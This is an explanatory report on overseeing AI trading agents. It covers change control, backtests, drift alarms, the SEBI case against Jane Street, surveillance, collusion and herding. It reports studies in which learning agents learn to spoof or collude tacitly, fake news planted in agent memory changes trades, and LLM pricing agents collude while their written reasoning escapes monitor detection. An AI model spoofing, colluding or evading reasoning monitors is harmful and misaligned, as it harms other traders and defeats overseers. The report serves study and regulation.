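A language-model agent can change without anyone at the firm editing it. If the firm rents the model, the supplier may update it, so the version that trades is no longer the one the validators tested. The firm can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers one. Otherwise it has to detect the change and retest the agent.

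Memory is a less obvious source of change. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes FinMem, a trading agent with a working memory for current data and three layers of long-term memory. It stores daily news in the shallow layer, quarterly reports in the intermediate layer and annual reports in the deep layer, and retrieves items from these layers when it decides on a trade. Two copies of FinMem with identical code and weights could therefore reach different decisions if they have stored different news.

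For change control, memory is therefore part of the model. In Ren and colleagues' example, the belief stored from a false Nvidia headline led to two purchases, but a fingerprint of the code and weights would have stayed the same. A firm could fingerprint the memory too, but the memory is supposed to change every day. It would be more practical to save a dated copy of the memory before each decision and to restrict which sources can write to the long-term layers.

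### Backtests with the answers included

Validators of trading models rely heavily on backtests, but a backtest of a language model can be unreliable if the model's training data includes text about the test period or what followed. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was given earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Instructing the model to ignore later knowledge did not help.

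*Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that the Sharpe ratios (return divided by risk) of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% when the test period moved past the end of their training data. A validator who approved such an agent on its earlier backtest would have relied on inflated results.

The obvious remedy is to test only on data from after the training data ends, which requires knowing that date. In another test in the survey, the 2026 models' actual knowledge ended three to six months before the date that the suppliers gave. An error in that direction only makes the validator discard some usable data. The larger problem is that a new model can be tested on only a few months of clean data, which may not include a market crisis.

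Researchers have also trained a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. ChronoGPT-Instruct, a set of these yearly models, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without that restriction. At least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent skill was therefore real. The result is encouraging for the technology, but a bank that rents a leading model cannot have a version trained for each year of its backtest.

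### Running the same decision twice

A fixed-rule program sends the same order each time it is run on the same inputs, so validators can trust that a tested case will turn out the same way in use, and auditors can recreate a disputed trade. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same inputs, so validators and auditors don't have the same assurance.

Ren and colleagues cite a replay study of financial agents that reportedly covered more than 4,700 reruns. Frontier models were repeatable between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20% to 42% accurate. A bank that chose its model for repeatability alone could therefore end up with one that is consistently wrong.

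Even an agent at the top of the frontier range is hard to audit by replay. If it repeats each decision 96% of the time, and the decisions are independent, a rerun of 20 decisions will match the original in full only 44% of the time. At 50% per decision, the rerun would match in full less than once in a million attempts. A failed replay is therefore poor evidence of tampering with the agent, and a successful one doesn't prove that the agent made the original decision for the same reason.

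Checking a supplier's update also takes more runs when the model's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose the approved version sells in 90% of reruns of a particular market situation and the updated version sells in 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a validator needs about 200 reruns of each version for that situation alone. If the program were repeatable, a single run of each version would show whether the order had changed.

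Firms need to save the evidence for a decision when the agent makes it, including anything the agent retrieved from memory, because they may not be able to recreate that evidence later. Validators can still use replays to measure how often an agent would act in a certain way.

Ren and colleagues propose an audit sub-agent, a separate AI that would work only from records it cannot alter and would cite a record for every statement. A human auditor could follow the citations to catch invented evidence, but this would not reveal evidence the sub-agent had overlooked. Current methods are poor at finding the decisive step in a failure, which suggests that overlooked evidence will be the bigger problem.

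### An alarm for drift

An agent can change unnoticed for a long time between periodic reviews. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes a measure that a firm could calculate continuously and compare with the measure's value at validation.

They call the quantity regret. It is the amount a strategy would lose, measured by its own objective, if it ignored current information and acted on averages. They prove that it equals the covariance between costs and decisions, added up along a path from no uncertainty to the full amount. Written with payoffs instead of costs, which reverses the sign, it is

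$$\text{regret} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\; x(\bar r + t(r-\bar r))\big)\,dt$$

where $r$ is the payoff per share, $\bar r$ is its average, and $x$ is the position that the strategy chooses. At $t = 0$ the strategy responds only to the average, and at $t = 1$ it responds to the actual payoff.

Suppose a share is equally likely to gain or lose $1, and the agent has a good forecast. It buys 100 shares before a gain and sells 100 short before a loss, so it makes $100 either way. If its objective subtracts $50 for the risk of a position that size, the agent scores $50. Without the forecast, it would hold nothing and score zero, so regret is $50.

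The plain covariance between payoffs and positions is $100 here, twice the regret. Aldridge and Krawciw show that this relationship holds whenever positions respond linearly to forecasts, as in standard portfolio optimisation with a fixed budget. In other cases the covariance is an upper limit. The firm can calculate it from observed data without access to the model's weights. If retraining left the agent responding half as strongly, the covariance would fall from $100 to $50, which could trigger a review long before the next scheduled one.

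The market can also change this number. If the share starts to gain or lose $2 instead of $1, an unchanged agent takes positions of 200 shares and the covariance rises to $400. A firm would need to adjust for volatility or accept many false alarms. Conversely, an agent could move from one group of shares to another without changing the covariance.

The method suits a portfolio optimiser with a known objective much better than a language model, whose choices may not be optimal for any objective the firm could write down. The exact version also requires rerunning the decisions. If the agent can decide differently given the same inputs, the firm would have to average over many reruns and restore the same memory before each one.

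A second alarm would stop the agent when signals inside the model indicate low confidence. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer these signals to the model's stated confidence. That is sensible because stated confidence can be unreliable, but a firm that rents its model may not have access to the internal signals.

Both alarms belong to the engineering layer of a four-layer proposal. Two other layers cover components from outside suppliers and the risk that many firms run similar strategies. The fourth, the policy layer, requires the firm to review an agent's reward function as carefully as any other risk policy. This review is probably the easiest of the proposals to carry out, and Byrd's experiment supports it. The reward in that experiment counted only profit and message costs, so a reviewer could have asked before training began what would stop the agent from spoofing.

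The evidence for the drift monitor comes from synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how often it would raise a false alarm on a trading desk. The evidence that firms need such a monitor is mixed. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for agentic AI, but the respondents chose to take part. They also examined regulatory filings by 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, and found that only 24 reported a formal governance policy. Some of the other 51 may have a policy they did not mention.

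## Market surveillance by exchanges and regulators

Exchanges and regulators oversee a trading agent from outside, through the orders it sends. Market surveillance means searching orders and trades for signs of manipulation, mostly after the trading is over.

India's case against Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, shows the process in unusual detail. In a 105-page order on 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four of the group's companies of manipulating an index of bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order. The case concerns algorithmic trading, but SEBI does not allege that a learning agent devised the strategy. Jane Street denies manipulation, and the appeal tribunal has not yet decided whether there was any.

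### From an alert to a sanction

Software has to do the first search because the records are too large for people to read. It groups accounts that seem to have the same owner, compares their orders with known patterns of manipulation, and raises alerts. Analysts discard the alerts that have an innocent explanation and ask firms to explain the rest. If an explanation is unconvincing, investigators collect messages, contracts and program logs, and the agency decides whether to bring a case.

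Reviewing alerts takes a lot of work even with a good detector. Suppose 100,000 accounts trade on a given day and ten of them are manipulating prices. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 innocent accounts. At half an hour per alert, reviewing one day of trading would take about 500 hours.

According to SEBI's order, the Jane Street case began with newspaper articles rather than a surveillance alert. Jane Street had sued another firm in the United States over the alleged theft of a trading strategy, and press reports in April 2024 revealed that the strategy involved Indian options.

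| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **April 2024** | SEBI reads the press reports and starts to analyse the group's trading |
| **July 2024** | SEBI asks the National Stock Exchange to examine the trades |
| **August 2024** | SEBI meets the firm, which explains its trades in writing |
| **November 2024** | The exchange delivers its report |
| **December 2024** | SEBI notices a few traders with by far the largest options risks on certain days, and forms a team to investigate |
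| **February 2025** | The team finds apparent violations, and the exchange sends a warning letter on SEBI's instructions |
| **May 2025** | SEBI observes more large positions of the same kind |
| **July 2025** | SEBI bars the four companies from trading and seizes their alleged gains |

SEBI issued its order 15 months after the press reports and 22 months after the earliest trading day in the order. It still had not completed its investigation, but it issued an interim order because the group could have moved its profits out of India. SEBI acknowledged that the ban might do irreparable harm if the firm turned out to be innocent.

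Jane Street argued before the appeal tribunal in September that investigations by both the regulator, Sebi, and the exchange, NSE, had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

### Linking the accounts

SEBI first identified the group's companies by the e-mail domain they gave when opening their trading accounts. It then confirmed the connection through financial statements and US regulatory filings. Two of the companies were Indian, one was from Singapore and one was from Hong Kong.

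The group's accounts would have looked quite different if examined separately. According to the order, one of the Indian companies made nearly all of the group's losses on shares between January 2023 and March 2025, while the Singapore and Hong Kong companies made about 90% of its profits on index options. Indian rules forbid foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, so the group needed an Indian company to do that trading.

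The same exchange handled the shares, futures and options, so it already had all the trades. The difficulty was connecting them across products and accounts. A similar record could be harder to assemble in the United States, because the US audit trail does not cover futures, which made up 58% of what the group bought on the morning that SEBI examined most closely.

### How detectors choose what to flag

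The simplest detectors apply a fixed rule, such as flagging any account that cancels large bids within a second of selling. Analysts can easily explain such an alert to a firm or a court, but a trader who learns the threshold can stay just outside it.

A detector can also compare traders with their own past behaviour. SEBI did this for 17 January 2024, when Jane Street traded 106.6 billion rupees of bank shares and futures, about five times as much as on the day before and four times as much as on the day after. But weekly options on the bank index expired on the 17th, which gives any options trader a reason to trade more, so comparing that day with other expiry days would have been fairer.

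Surveillance software can also use two kinds of machine learning that Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl describe for trading programs in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled, so a detector would learn from past cases of manipulation. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, so a detector would flag whatever is unusual, which could include a legal new strategy.

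The success of ReguSim's simple classifier showed that labels can make a large difference, but its labelled examples came from a simulator. Real labelled examples are scarce because cases take years to finish. SEBI's order lists 21 days of alleged manipulation, the first in August 2023. More than three years later, nobody can safely label those days because the firm may still win the case.

The remaining days are also hard to label. SEBI says it has yet to investigate the group's trading on those days, so a detector trained to treat them all as free of manipulation might learn to ignore the pattern it was meant to catch.

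SEBI instead used the group's profits to choose which trading days to examine. It ranked the days by the group's profit on bank-index options, took the top 30, and kept the 19 on which options expired. After studying the trades minute by minute, it kept 17 of these and added one from its preliminary review.

This is a sensible way to find days worth studying, and SEBI stresses that profit is not evidence of wrongdoing. But this method cannot show how often the firm traded the same way and lost money. If such losses were common, the trades would look more like an ordinary strategy that sometimes worked.

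### Regulators' own AI tools

Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications by December 2026. Both uses are relevant to the Jane Street case. SEBI formed its team after noticing that a few traders consistently held the largest options risks on expiry days. Software that ranks exposures every day could detect this pattern much sooner, without labelled examples of manipulation.

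Monitoring communications can help establish intent. If two traders plan a spoof in a chat, a language model may find the conversation among millions of harmless ones, but a trading agent that learns to spoof by itself may leave no such conversation.

Regulators may not know that an AI agent is involved. In May 2024 a subcommittee advising the CFTC, the US futures regulator, listed surveillance and fraud detection among the tasks that AI could improve, but said it lacked direct knowledge of which registered firms were using AI. Even when firms disclosed that they used it, the subcommittee could not always tell what type of AI it was or what it was for. One of its recommendations was more money for technical expertise at the agency.

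### The trades of 17 January 2024

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On expiry day, the closing level of the index determines what the options pay.

A trader who can move the share prices can therefore change the value of the options. On 17 January 2024, options trading was equivalent to 353 times the value of trading in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million traders bought or sold the options, and SEBI says many of them based their prices on an index they did not trade.

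The index opened sharply lower that day after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. The table shows what Jane Street did next, according to the order. The options figure is the value of a share position that would gain or lose about as much as the options from a small move in the index.

| | Bank shares and futures | Bank-index options |
|---|---|---|
| **9:15 to 11:47** | Bought 43.7 billion rupees | Took a bearish position equivalent to 321.1 billion rupees |
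| **11:49 to 15:30** | Sold 53.7 billion rupees | Closed part of the position and let the rest expire |
| **Result for the day** | Lost 0.6 billion rupees | Gained 7.3 billion rupees |

According to SEBI, the morning purchases supported the index. That made calls more expensive and puts cheaper, so the firm could sell calls and buy puts at good prices. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down, and the options paid off. The firm gained about $87 million on the options at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 12 times its loss on shares and futures.

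The firm stood to profit if the index fell. A 1% fall would have cost it about 0.4 billion rupees on the shares and futures it bought in the morning, but earned it about 3.2 billion on the options.

SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, the firm allegedly marked the close, meaning it traded heavily near the end of the day to move the closing price in favour of its options.

The remaining three days were in May 2025, after the warning letter, and involved a different index, the Nifty 50. On 15 May the firm bought heavily in futures during the last two hours but, according to SEBI, not in the shares. A detector designed to catch the earlier share purchases would have missed this. Wang and Wellman's simulated manipulator evaded each existing detector in a similar way.

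### How strong is the evidence?

To show that Jane Street moved prices, SEBI compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade just before it and added up the differences. In ICICI Bank shares, the morning's total was +1,652.85 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659.30 rupees for everyone else, so the share price fell by 6.45 rupees overall.

The totals are large because the method counts the same small movement again and again. Suppose sellers are offering a share at 10.01 rupees and buyers are bidding 10.00. Someone sells at 10.00, Jane Street buys at 10.01, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 rounds, the method attributes a 10-rupee rise to Jane Street and a 10-rupee fall to everyone else, although the price has only moved between 10.00 and 10.01.

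For the index as a whole, SEBI attributes +49,048 points of movement to Jane Street and −49,194 points to the rest of the market. The index had opened at 46,574, so if these figures measured real effects, it would have fallen below zero without Jane Street. The figures therefore do not measure how far the firm moved the index, though they do show that it often paid the seller's price instead of waiting for a better one.

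The timing of the trades is better evidence. In the first eight minutes of trading, the index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3%, while the firm bought 5.7 billion rupees of shares and futures in the six largest banks. The firm was by far the largest net buyer that morning. Still, the index had just fallen 3% at the open and might have recovered part of that loss without the firm's buying.

### Hedging, arbitrage or manipulation

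Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". Delta measures how much an option's value changes when the index moves. A firm with a bearish options position can reduce its risk by buying the shares, which is an ordinary hedge.

The trades might also be arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If options traders were too optimistic that morning, a firm could sell them the index through options and buy the cheaper shares. ECGI, a corporate governance institute, describes the case as blurring the line between aggressive arbitrage and manipulation.

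The shares and futures covered only about 14% of the options position, which weakens both explanations. It does not rule them out, because a full hedge in shares would have cost more than the day's entire turnover in the 12 banks (292 billion rupees), and the firm could not have bought that much without moving prices even further.

The afternoon sales are harder to explain. The firm started to sell its shares and futures at 11:49, but its bearish exposure from options expiring that day did not peak until 13:53, at 466 billion rupees. A firm hedging that exposure would have kept its shares and futures or bought more. Positions in other products might explain the sales, but the firm would have to show what those positions were.

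SEBI's main argument is that the share trades made no sense on their own. Over the 15 days, the firm lost 2 billion rupees on bank shares and futures and made 39 billion on the options. This fits manipulation, but a hedge can also lose money on one side while the other side gains. The loss is therefore weaker evidence than the sale of the hedge while the risk was still large.

### The appeal

Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports Jane Street's argument that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading. The firm's lawyer told the tribunal that the shares had risen when it sold. If that is true of the days in SEBI's order, it seriously weakens the regulator's account of the afternoon sales.

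To prepare its defence, Jane Street asked for order logs with times, prices, quantities and the names of the traders on the other side. SEBI replied that it had already supplied everything it relied on, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It had removed the other traders' names as irrelevant because it did not accuse the firm of colluding with them. SEBI also said the firm should explain its trades instead of asking for more documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026).

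The firm has a good case for access to the logs. SEBI's measure of price impact depends on what everyone else was doing when the firm traded, and the firm's own records don't show that. The same problem would arise if a regulator accused a firm on the basis of a detector's score, because the firm could not test the score without the data behind it.

On 9 December 2026 the Securities Appellate Tribunal (SAT) directed SEBI to hand over additional documents, according to Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether Jane Street manipulated the index. The detailed order was still to come, according to Moneycontrol's *SAT से Jane Street को मिली आंशिक राहत* (2026).

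Jane Street has deposited the 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million; Fortune, 2025) that SEBI calls unlawful gains. SEBI then lifted the trading ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

In September 2026, SEBI acted on a similar pattern at two related companies. It accused them of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit from options on them, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

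### When nobody chose the pattern

SEBI alleged that the firm had violated two provisions of Indian regulations. One forbids "knowingly" creating a false or misleading appearance of trading. The other covers "any act or omission amounting to manipulation of the price of a security" and does not mention knowledge. SEBI still argued that the firm had acted deliberately.

SEBI inferred purpose largely from repetition. Because the same reversal happened on 15 days, it concluded that the firm's trading systems "were clearly designed to reverse" the morning's trades. This is a reasonable inference about a program that people wrote, since somebody had to decide that it would buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon.

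Repeated spoofing by a learning agent shows that the agent has learned the strategy, but not that anyone wanted it to. Byrd's agent repeated its spoofing because training had rewarded it.

In the United States, spoofing is hard to identify from order records alone because the offence depends on the intent to cancel an order before it trades. Suppose two traders each bid for 50,000 shares and cancel a minute later. The first wanted the shares until bad news arrived, while the second always planned to cancel. Only the second is spoofing, but their order records could be identical.

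If the second trader is a learning agent, an investigator has to find a person with the necessary intent. A developer may have noticed the false bids in testing and kept them because they were profitable, or a trader may have asked for an agent that misleads other traders. If nobody did anything like this, the regulator may be unable to prove the offence even if it can show the whole pattern and its effect on prices.

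Azzutti and colleagues argue that existing law is generally inadequate for AI trading because an AI system could manipulate a market regardless of human intent. They recommend both rules that apply before an AI system trades and sanctions afterwards. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* recommends that firms adopt specific policies on insider trading by AI systems, because these systems do not face the social pressure and criminal penalties that people do. A fine changes an agent's behavior only if the firm responds by retraining or restricting the agent.

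Regulators can avoid having to prove intent by enforcing rules about controls. The SEC had to show that Knight Capital's order checks were inadequate, not that the firm meant to send millions of unwanted orders. A similar case against the owner of a spoofing agent would depend on whether the firm had tested and monitored the agent properly. That case would be easier to prove than spoofing, but a firm with good controls could still own an agent that manipulates prices in a way nobody foresaw.

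A warning letter can also help establish what a firm knew. SEBI treated the trades of May 2025 as especially serious because the exchange had told the firm in February to stop such trading. If a regulator tells a firm that its agent appears to be spoofing and describes the orders, and the firm keeps running the agent unchanged, it can no longer claim that nobody knew what the agent was doing. The letter doesn't show what anyone intended before it arrived.

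## Herding, collusion and trading halts across the market

In the Jane Street case, SEBI could name the four companies whose trades it objected to, but some harms from AI trading have no such culprit. Even if every agent passes its firm's order checks and stays within its mandate, the agents together can keep a price away from its true value or all sell at once. Researchers have mostly studied two of these harms, collusion and herding. When the result is a crash, exchanges mainly respond by pausing trading.

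### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose two trading agents both discover that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $11.00. Every share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both compete** | 333 each | $10.67 | $111 each |
| **Both hold back** | 250 each | $10.50 | $125 each |
| **One holds back, the other cheats** | 250 and 375 | $10.63 | $94 and $141 |

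When both agents compete, neither can do better by changing only its own order. Both would earn more by buying less, but then each could gain another $16 by cheating. If the other agent responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater loses $28, so cheating is no longer profitable. The agents don't need to communicate, because each can tell from the final price what the other did.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether reinforcement-learning traders would find such an arrangement by themselves. In their simulated market, a few informed traders (two in the basic version) know something about an asset's value, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price. Each informed trader learns by Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of the reward from each action, as Byrd's agent does. The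 informed traders earned more than they would have in competition, even though they could not send each other messages and nobody told them to cooperate.

The agents reached this outcome in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they learned something like the arrangement in the table. When the experimenters forced one agent to trade aggressively, the price moved and the other agent responded by trading aggressively too.

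When there is a lot of random trading, agents can't tell from the price who cheated, so this kind of punishment cannot work. Profits stayed above the competitive level anyway, because of a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Imagine that an aggressive trade earns $110 or loses $90 with equal probability, for an average of $10, while a cautious trade always earns $8. An agent starts with the correct estimate of $10 for the aggressive trade and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. One loss takes the estimate to zero, so the agent switches to the cautious trade and never finds out that it was unlucky. A win takes the estimate to $20, but the agent keeps making aggressive trades, so later losses can still make it switch. Agents with this bias all end up trading cautiously, and they all earn more as a result.

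Order checks would not catch either kind of collusion, since a colluding agent sends smaller orders than a competing one. To its own firm, it looks like a profitable agent that takes little risk. The collusion harms the people who trade with the agent and anyone who relies on the price, which in the example stops at $10.50 instead of $10.67. Investigators would find no agreement between the firms.

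Conditions are close to ideal for collusion when simple learners face the same few opponents for a very long time. More competitors make it harder. With ten traders in the example above, a trader who cheats gains $51 and loses only $17 in each round of punishment, so the others would have to punish for four rounds instead of two. Newcomers to a real market also make collusion harder, because they have not learned restraint.

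### What a model's reasoning gives away

A supervisor might hope to detect collusion by reading the reasoning that a language-model agent writes out. Lee and Park (2026) tested part of this idea in *Faithful yet Collusive*, using the pricing experiment mentioned earlier. Two or three firms, all run by the same model, sold similar products for 300 rounds. In each round, the model received each firm's last price, its rivals' last prices and its total profit, reasoned step by step, and set the firm's new price.

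The collusion score compares average profit $\bar\pi$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the profit of a perfect cartel $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

A score of zero means full competition, one means a perfect cartel, and a negative score means a price war. In the share example, where profits are $111 under full competition and $125 under a perfect cartel, an average profit of $118 would score about 0.5.

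| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −2.20 | −1.57 |

Lee and Park then compared the influences each model wrote about with those that statistical tests found in its prices. GPT-5 had the best match of the nine models. A regulator who treated a mismatch as the warning sign would therefore have ranked GPT-5 as the least suspicious, although its profits were well above the competitive level.

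Sonnet, by contrast, wrote openly about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a regulator who read the text could have identified the coordination. The paper's subtitle overstates the result by saying that monitoring a model's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Nobody in the experiment read the reasoning and judged whether the firms were colluding. Lee and Park classified the models' stated intentions from the models' wording, and the match score mostly measures whether a model mentions the right influences. Their more careful conclusion, that such monitoring is not enough on its own, is well supported.

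The scores are rough, because each model had only six runs with three firms, and Sonnet's results under one of the two prompts varied widely (mean 0.41, standard deviation 0.69). The models are also more than a year old. Collusion is easier in product pricing than in a stock market, because each firm sees its rivals' exact prices, while a trader sees one price that combines everyone's orders.

Lee and Park suggest testing the outcomes instead, for example by checking whether prices stay above the competitive level. The experimenters could calculate that level from their own formulas, but nobody knows the competitive price of a share. Lee and Park also suggest giving an agent hypothetical moves by its rivals and watching its response. A firm could do this before launching a trading agent, by replaying a market in which someone suddenly trades more aggressively and checking whether the agent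 retaliates. Lee and Park warn that an agent might recognise such a test and adapt its reasoning.

### Measuring herding

A common measure of herding comes from a 1992 study of pension funds by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. For one share over one period, it is

$$H = |p - \bar p| - E|p - \bar p|$$

where $p$ is the fraction of active traders who were buying the share, and $\bar p$ is the average of that fraction across all shares. The second term is the gap that would arise by chance if every trader decided independently.

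Suppose ten agents trade a stock in a period when half of all traders are buying. If nine of the ten buy, the gap between their proportion of buyers and the market's is 0.40. Ten coin tosses produce an average gap of 0.12, and subtracting this gives an $H$ of 0.28, which is strong herding. If six of the ten buy, the gap is 0.10 and $H$ is −0.02, no more than chance would explain. With 100 agents, the average gap from chance is only 0.04, so 60 buyers would give an $H$ of 0.06.

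The measure counts traders, so a large seller has the same weight as a small one. It also cannot show why traders traded in the same direction, since they may have copied each other or all read the same news. Calculating it requires records of each firm's trades, which firms treat as confidential.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In September 2025, a Federal Reserve experiment tested language models on a laboratory trading task that finance professionals had done years before. Traders take turns receiving a private signal about whether an asset is good or bad, seeing the earlier trades, and then buying, selling or doing nothing. In this task, herding means following the majority against one's own signal.

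Ignoring one's own signal to copy earlier traders is usually a mistake when the price already reflects what they knew. Suppose an asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Two traders buy, and everyone concludes that both had good signals. The chance that the asset is worth $100 is now 84%, so the price is $84. The third trader gets a bad signal, which lowers that trader's estimate to 70%. The asset is then worth only $70 to the third trader, who should sell at $84.

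The models mostly followed their own signals and made more rational decisions than the people had. In another version of the game, traders knew there was a 95% chance that an earlier trade was informed, but the market maker put the chance at only 14%, so prices reacted too little to past trades. If the price in the example had risen only to $55, the third trader should have bought despite the bad signal. Models explicitly told to maximise profit could herd in such cases.

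*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models trading in experimental markets did not reliably produce the large bubbles that people produce. The models' behaviour was comparatively consistent and rational.

Results from simulated stock markets are more worrying. In one open-source simulation, language models trading through an order book kept closely to the strategies in their prompts, so agents with similar prompts responded alike. Its designers warned that this could worsen instability if many agents relied on similar models.

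These results are compatible because the experimenters gave the agents different information. In the laboratory, each trader received a separately drawn signal, so a trader who ignored the crowd added new information to the market. In the simulation, agents with similar instructions read the same market data and had little private information that could lead them to disagree. An agent that never copies anyone will still trade with the crowd if it has the same information and reasons in the same way. The Federal Reserve experiment built its 32 agents from the average responses of four models, so it was not designed to show what happens when many firms use the same model.

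Trading agents can also act on the same bad information. Ren and colleagues describe a test that wrote fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. If many agents read the same fake item, each would be following its own signal, as in the laboratory, but all the signals would be false.

### Weak correlation, large orders

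Agents don't have to agree very often to move a market. If $n$ agents each buy or sell $s$ shares with equal probability, and any two of their decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical size (standard deviation) of their combined net order is

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 agents trading 1,000 shares each, independent decisions mostly cancel out and leave a typical net order of about 32,000 shares. If the correlation $\rho$ between any two agents' decisions is 0.2, the typical net order is about 448,000 shares, or 14 times as much. At that correlation, two agents choose the same side 60% of the time instead of 50%, which a validator comparing two agents from different firms would probably not think worth reporting.

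Correlation also makes the net order grow faster as more agents join the market. Doubling the number of agents raises the typical net order by about 40% if they decide independently, but roughly doubles it at a correlation of 0.2.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has probably said more in public about this risk than any other central bank, and its tone has changed. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*), but he listed herding as a possible future risk.

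Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the letter described scenario analysis and simulations, including tests focused on herding.

The simulation work is a joint project with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to study stress and possible interventions, according to BIS project slides. They had not reported results when the BIS described the project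 in June. Because the project studies how managers divide a portfolio, it should reveal more about herding over days or weeks than about a crash that lasts minutes.

On 30 June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden argued in *Agents of change* that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift. She suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human for every action an agent takes.

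Reuters treated the speech as a possible change of policy, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). The speech was more tentative and proposed no specific rule.

In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

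Business Quarter also reports figures from an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that acted within defined limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures may include agents that handle complaints as well as agents that trade. The Bank is concerned about what agents could do as their use grows, rather than about a market crisis they have already caused.

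### Would diversity and supervision be enough?

Sceptics can cite the same figures, since most agents work under human control and firms differ in their data, goals, clients and time horizons. A pension fund's agent may want to buy the shares that a hedge fund's agent is selling. Human approval times also vary between firms, which spreads the orders out. Gong argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them.

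In experiments where simulated investors decided whether to withdraw their money, reinforcement learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models held more varied beliefs, which made their behaviour harder to predict and weakened their coordination.

Trading agents may behave alike even when their models come from different suppliers. The models may have learned from much of the same text and may read the same news feed. Firms can also run different models under the same risk rule. If a hundred firms tell their agents to sell after a 5% loss, the agents will sell together even if they chose their investments differently. In a recent simulation of AI wealth managers, relying on fewer models led the agents to crowd into the same assets, but it did not drive mass selling of the whole index. Changing how automatically the agents acted reduced the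 risk of mass selling, while changing their opinions did not.

That result favours human supervision over diversity, at least for mass selling. Supervision protects best when events are slow. A supervisor can question an agent's decision to sell if prices fall over three days, but if they fall over three minutes, the quickest option is to switch the agent off, and supervisors at other firms may well do the same.

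### Ways to stop trading

Exchanges have tools that work without knowing why prices are moving. The table shows the main ones in US share trading.

| Tool | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Price band** | A share stays at its limit for 15 seconds; the limit is usually 5% or 10% from its average price over the past five minutes | Five-minute pause in that share on every exchange |
| **Market-wide halt** | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15-minute pause in all shares; a 20% fall ends trading for the day |
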